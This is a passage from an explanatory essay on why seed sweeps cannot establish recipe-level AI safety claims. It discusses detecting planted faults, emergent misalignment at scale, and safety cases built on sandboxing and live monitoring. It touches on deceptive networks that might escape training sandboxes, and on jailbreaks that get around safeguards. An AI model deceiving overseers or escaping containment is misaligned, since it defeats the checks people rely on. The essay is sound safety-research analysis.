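Running more seeds of one training recipe cannot establish a safety claim that covers other recipes. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, detection scores barely changed between networks that differed only in seed, but changed a great deal with the method used to plant the fault.

The same can happen with ordinary safety measurements. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, increased average harmfulness in the fine-tuned Llama models but had no discernible effect in the Mistral ones. A team that studied only Llama could have reported that higher temperatures make fine-tuned models more harmful, and testing more Llama siblings would only have made the team more confident. A team that tested just one Llama sibling might have missed the effect even in Llama, because the siblings'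 scores at the two temperatures overlapped.

The choice of measure can also suit one family better than another. On requests for hate speech, Fraser and colleagues used a tool from Google to estimate how toxic each answer would seem to a reader. Fine-tuning on Dolly clearly raised the average toxicity of Mistral's answers. It changed the toxicity of Llama's much less, although Llama fulfilled more and more of the unsafe requests. A method that looked only for toxic text would have caught much of the damage in one model and underestimated it in the other. (This comparison used one network from each family.)

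A team therefore needs to vary the base model, the way the fault gets in and the kind of fault before it claims that a method works in general. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that the base model deserves particular attention. The team should also set some recipes aside while it develops the method and test the finished method on them. If the team adjusts the method until it works on every available recipe, the method's success on those recipes will overstate how well it works on new ones.

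### When nobody can afford a second frontier run

Developers do not normally repeat the pretraining of a leading commercial model just to see how the copies differ, because each run costs too much. They can get part of that information more cheaply.

One option is to run the sweep on small networks, which take little enough compute to train with many seeds. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards. But results from small networks may not carry over to a large model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study of emergent misalignment, only models with more than 200 billion weights consistently became misaligned, so a sweep of small models would have been falsely reassuring. It is better to repeat the sweep at several sizes and measure how the failure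 rate changes. A rate that rises with size is a warning, while a flat rate is some reason to expect the same at the next size up, though a failure could still appear abruptly.

Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict a large model's error from small models. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the computation spent on training, are accurate enough for laboratories to use in planning large runs. Researchers have made some progress on predicting benchmark scores, but they are only beginning to predict memorization and social bias this way.

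A developer can also take one pretrained network and repeat only its fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This measures the variation from those stages but not from pretraining, which the developer can estimate from a full sweep of small models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small models show a standard deviation of 3 points from the pretraining seed and 4 points from the fine-tuning seed, or √(3² + 4²) = 5 points in total. If repeated fine-tuning of the large model also gives 4 points, the developer should expect newly pretrained large models to vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points. This estimate assumes that pretraining adds the same variation at both sizes, which may be untested, but it is better than treating that variation as zero.

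A developer can also use checkpoints from a single run. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained checkpoints of a large model were a better guide to which text it would memorize than smaller, fully trained models. Neither was good enough, and the problem is still open. Checkpoints can't show how often a trait appears across runs, since they all come from the same starting weights, but they do show when it appeared in this one. A developer could also continue a checkpoint several times with the remaining data in different orders. If every branch ends up with the trait, the earlier part of the run had probably settled it, but if only some do, the outcome still depended on chance at that point.

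### Would larger models vary less?

If large models varied less than small ones, a single frontier run would be better evidence about its training recipe than sweeps of small networks suggest. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that larger models should converge because a network that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world than one that does only a few, and larger networks are better at finding workable ones.

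The evidence for convergence is modest. Huh and colleagues checked whether vision models and language models treat the same items as similar to one another. Agreement rose as the language models improved, but only to about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Critics have since objected that common similarity measures tend to rise with a network's width and depth for statistical reasons, so part of the trend may be an artefact of size.

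Even a convincing demonstration of the hypothesis would not settle much about safety, because it concerns how networks represent ordinary material, while safety claims often depend on rare behaviour in unusual situations. McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERTs scored almost the same as each other on ordinary examples but very differently on unusual ones. Itzhak and colleagues' base models also kept distinct patterns of bias after fine-tuning on the same data, although at 7 and 11 billion weights they are too small to be much evidence about frontier models.

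If large models do vary less from seed to seed, testing one of them would reveal more about the others, but retraining with a new seed would be less likely to remove a fault.

### A safety case for a network that does not exist yet

Companies in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries often have to justify a system's safety in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea earlier, during training. It proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a future goal because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level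 of capability.

A developer can test the weights it plans to deploy, but a safety case for continuing a training run is partly about weights that the run has yet to produce. Tests on the latest checkpoint show how the network behaves now. To argue that the rest of the run will not make it dangerous, the developer needs a recipe claim, meaning a claim about what this kind of training usually does to a network like this one. The evidence for that claim has to come largely from other runs. According to thezvi's summary, the guidelines include some such evidence in the form of analysis of earlier runs and backtesting, which presumably means checking whether the company's alignment tests would have caught past problems.

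Much of the rest of a safety claim depends less on what the network turns out to be like. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as tamper-proof records of what agents do, live monitoring that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm, and using checkpoints from frontier runs to look for gaps in the sandboxes, the closed environments where models train. A sandbox that no available model can escape will contain an honest network and a deceptive one equally well. But the claim that it will hold still assumes that the training recipe won't produce a finished network that can escape where the checkpoints could not.

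OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and keeps frontier training off the live internet. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains access to more people and systems, and the model needs a safety review before each new stage. This order is sensible because it relies least on alignment when the evidence for it is weakest. But a company that approves a large run because smaller ones went well is still assuming that their results carry over. Its safety case should state that assumption and give the number of runs, seeds and sizes behind it.

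### Fixing the model or fixing the recipe

Biderman and colleagues think the field pays too much attention to finished models and that developers leave mistakes to be corrected after training. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias in the network stayed. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to find out why training produces such behaviour, so that they can predict it before a run, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training that gives the properties they want. Unlike a patch to one network, an explanation of the training process applies to every network that the process produces.

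A count of clean siblings supports a bound for one exact recipe, and the bound no longer strictly applies once the developer changes the data. Knowing why the siblings are clean would make recipe claims much stronger, because it would help the developer judge whether the change matters. Itzhak and colleagues reach a similar view from their results and suggest that developers might do better to tackle biases during pretraining than afterwards.

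The best objection is that developers are releasing models now, and people need protection from those models before anyone has a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary. But they argue that failures such as jailbreaks, in which users write prompts that get around a model's safeguards, keep recurring because developers only patch finished models. They say research on training would supplement those patches.

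Their reply is convincing as advice on what to study, but it does not help someone who has to approve a particular model this month. That person needs tests of the model itself, even if the recipe is well understood, because the same recipe can produce different networks. Understanding the recipe becomes more useful over a series of releases. A developer has to repeat its tests and patches for every new model, and OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra within a month of GPT-6 Astra. What a developer learns about a recipe can carry over from one release to the next.

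If the seed determines whether a fault appears, even the best possible theory of training can give only a probability. Biderman and colleagues still think such a theory is worth pursuing, since thermodynamics and genetics explain random processes statistically. Researchers would use a seed sweep to measure those probabilities and check the theory's predictions.

The table shows the wording that each claim could support, with invented results.

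| Claim | Evidence needed | Wording warranted |
|---|---|---|
| This model lacks the harmful mechanism | Tests of the released weights, and a detection rate measured on networks that have the mechanism | "We found nothing in this model, using a tool that finds the mechanism in about 80% of the networks that have it." |
| This recipe yields safe models | Siblings with new seeds at every stage of training that the claim covers, including the runs that went badly | "None of 25 siblings had the fault, so we are 95% confident that it affects no more than about 11% of networks from this recipe." |
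| This probe will work after retraining | A new check on each retrained network, and a new probe after fresh pretraining | "Our procedure gave a working probe in all ten siblings, and we will check it again on the next model." |
| This method finds such faults in general | Networks from several recipes and base models, some of them set aside while the method was in development | "The method found the fault in 9 of the 12 recipes we tried, and in 2 of the 3 that we had set aside." |
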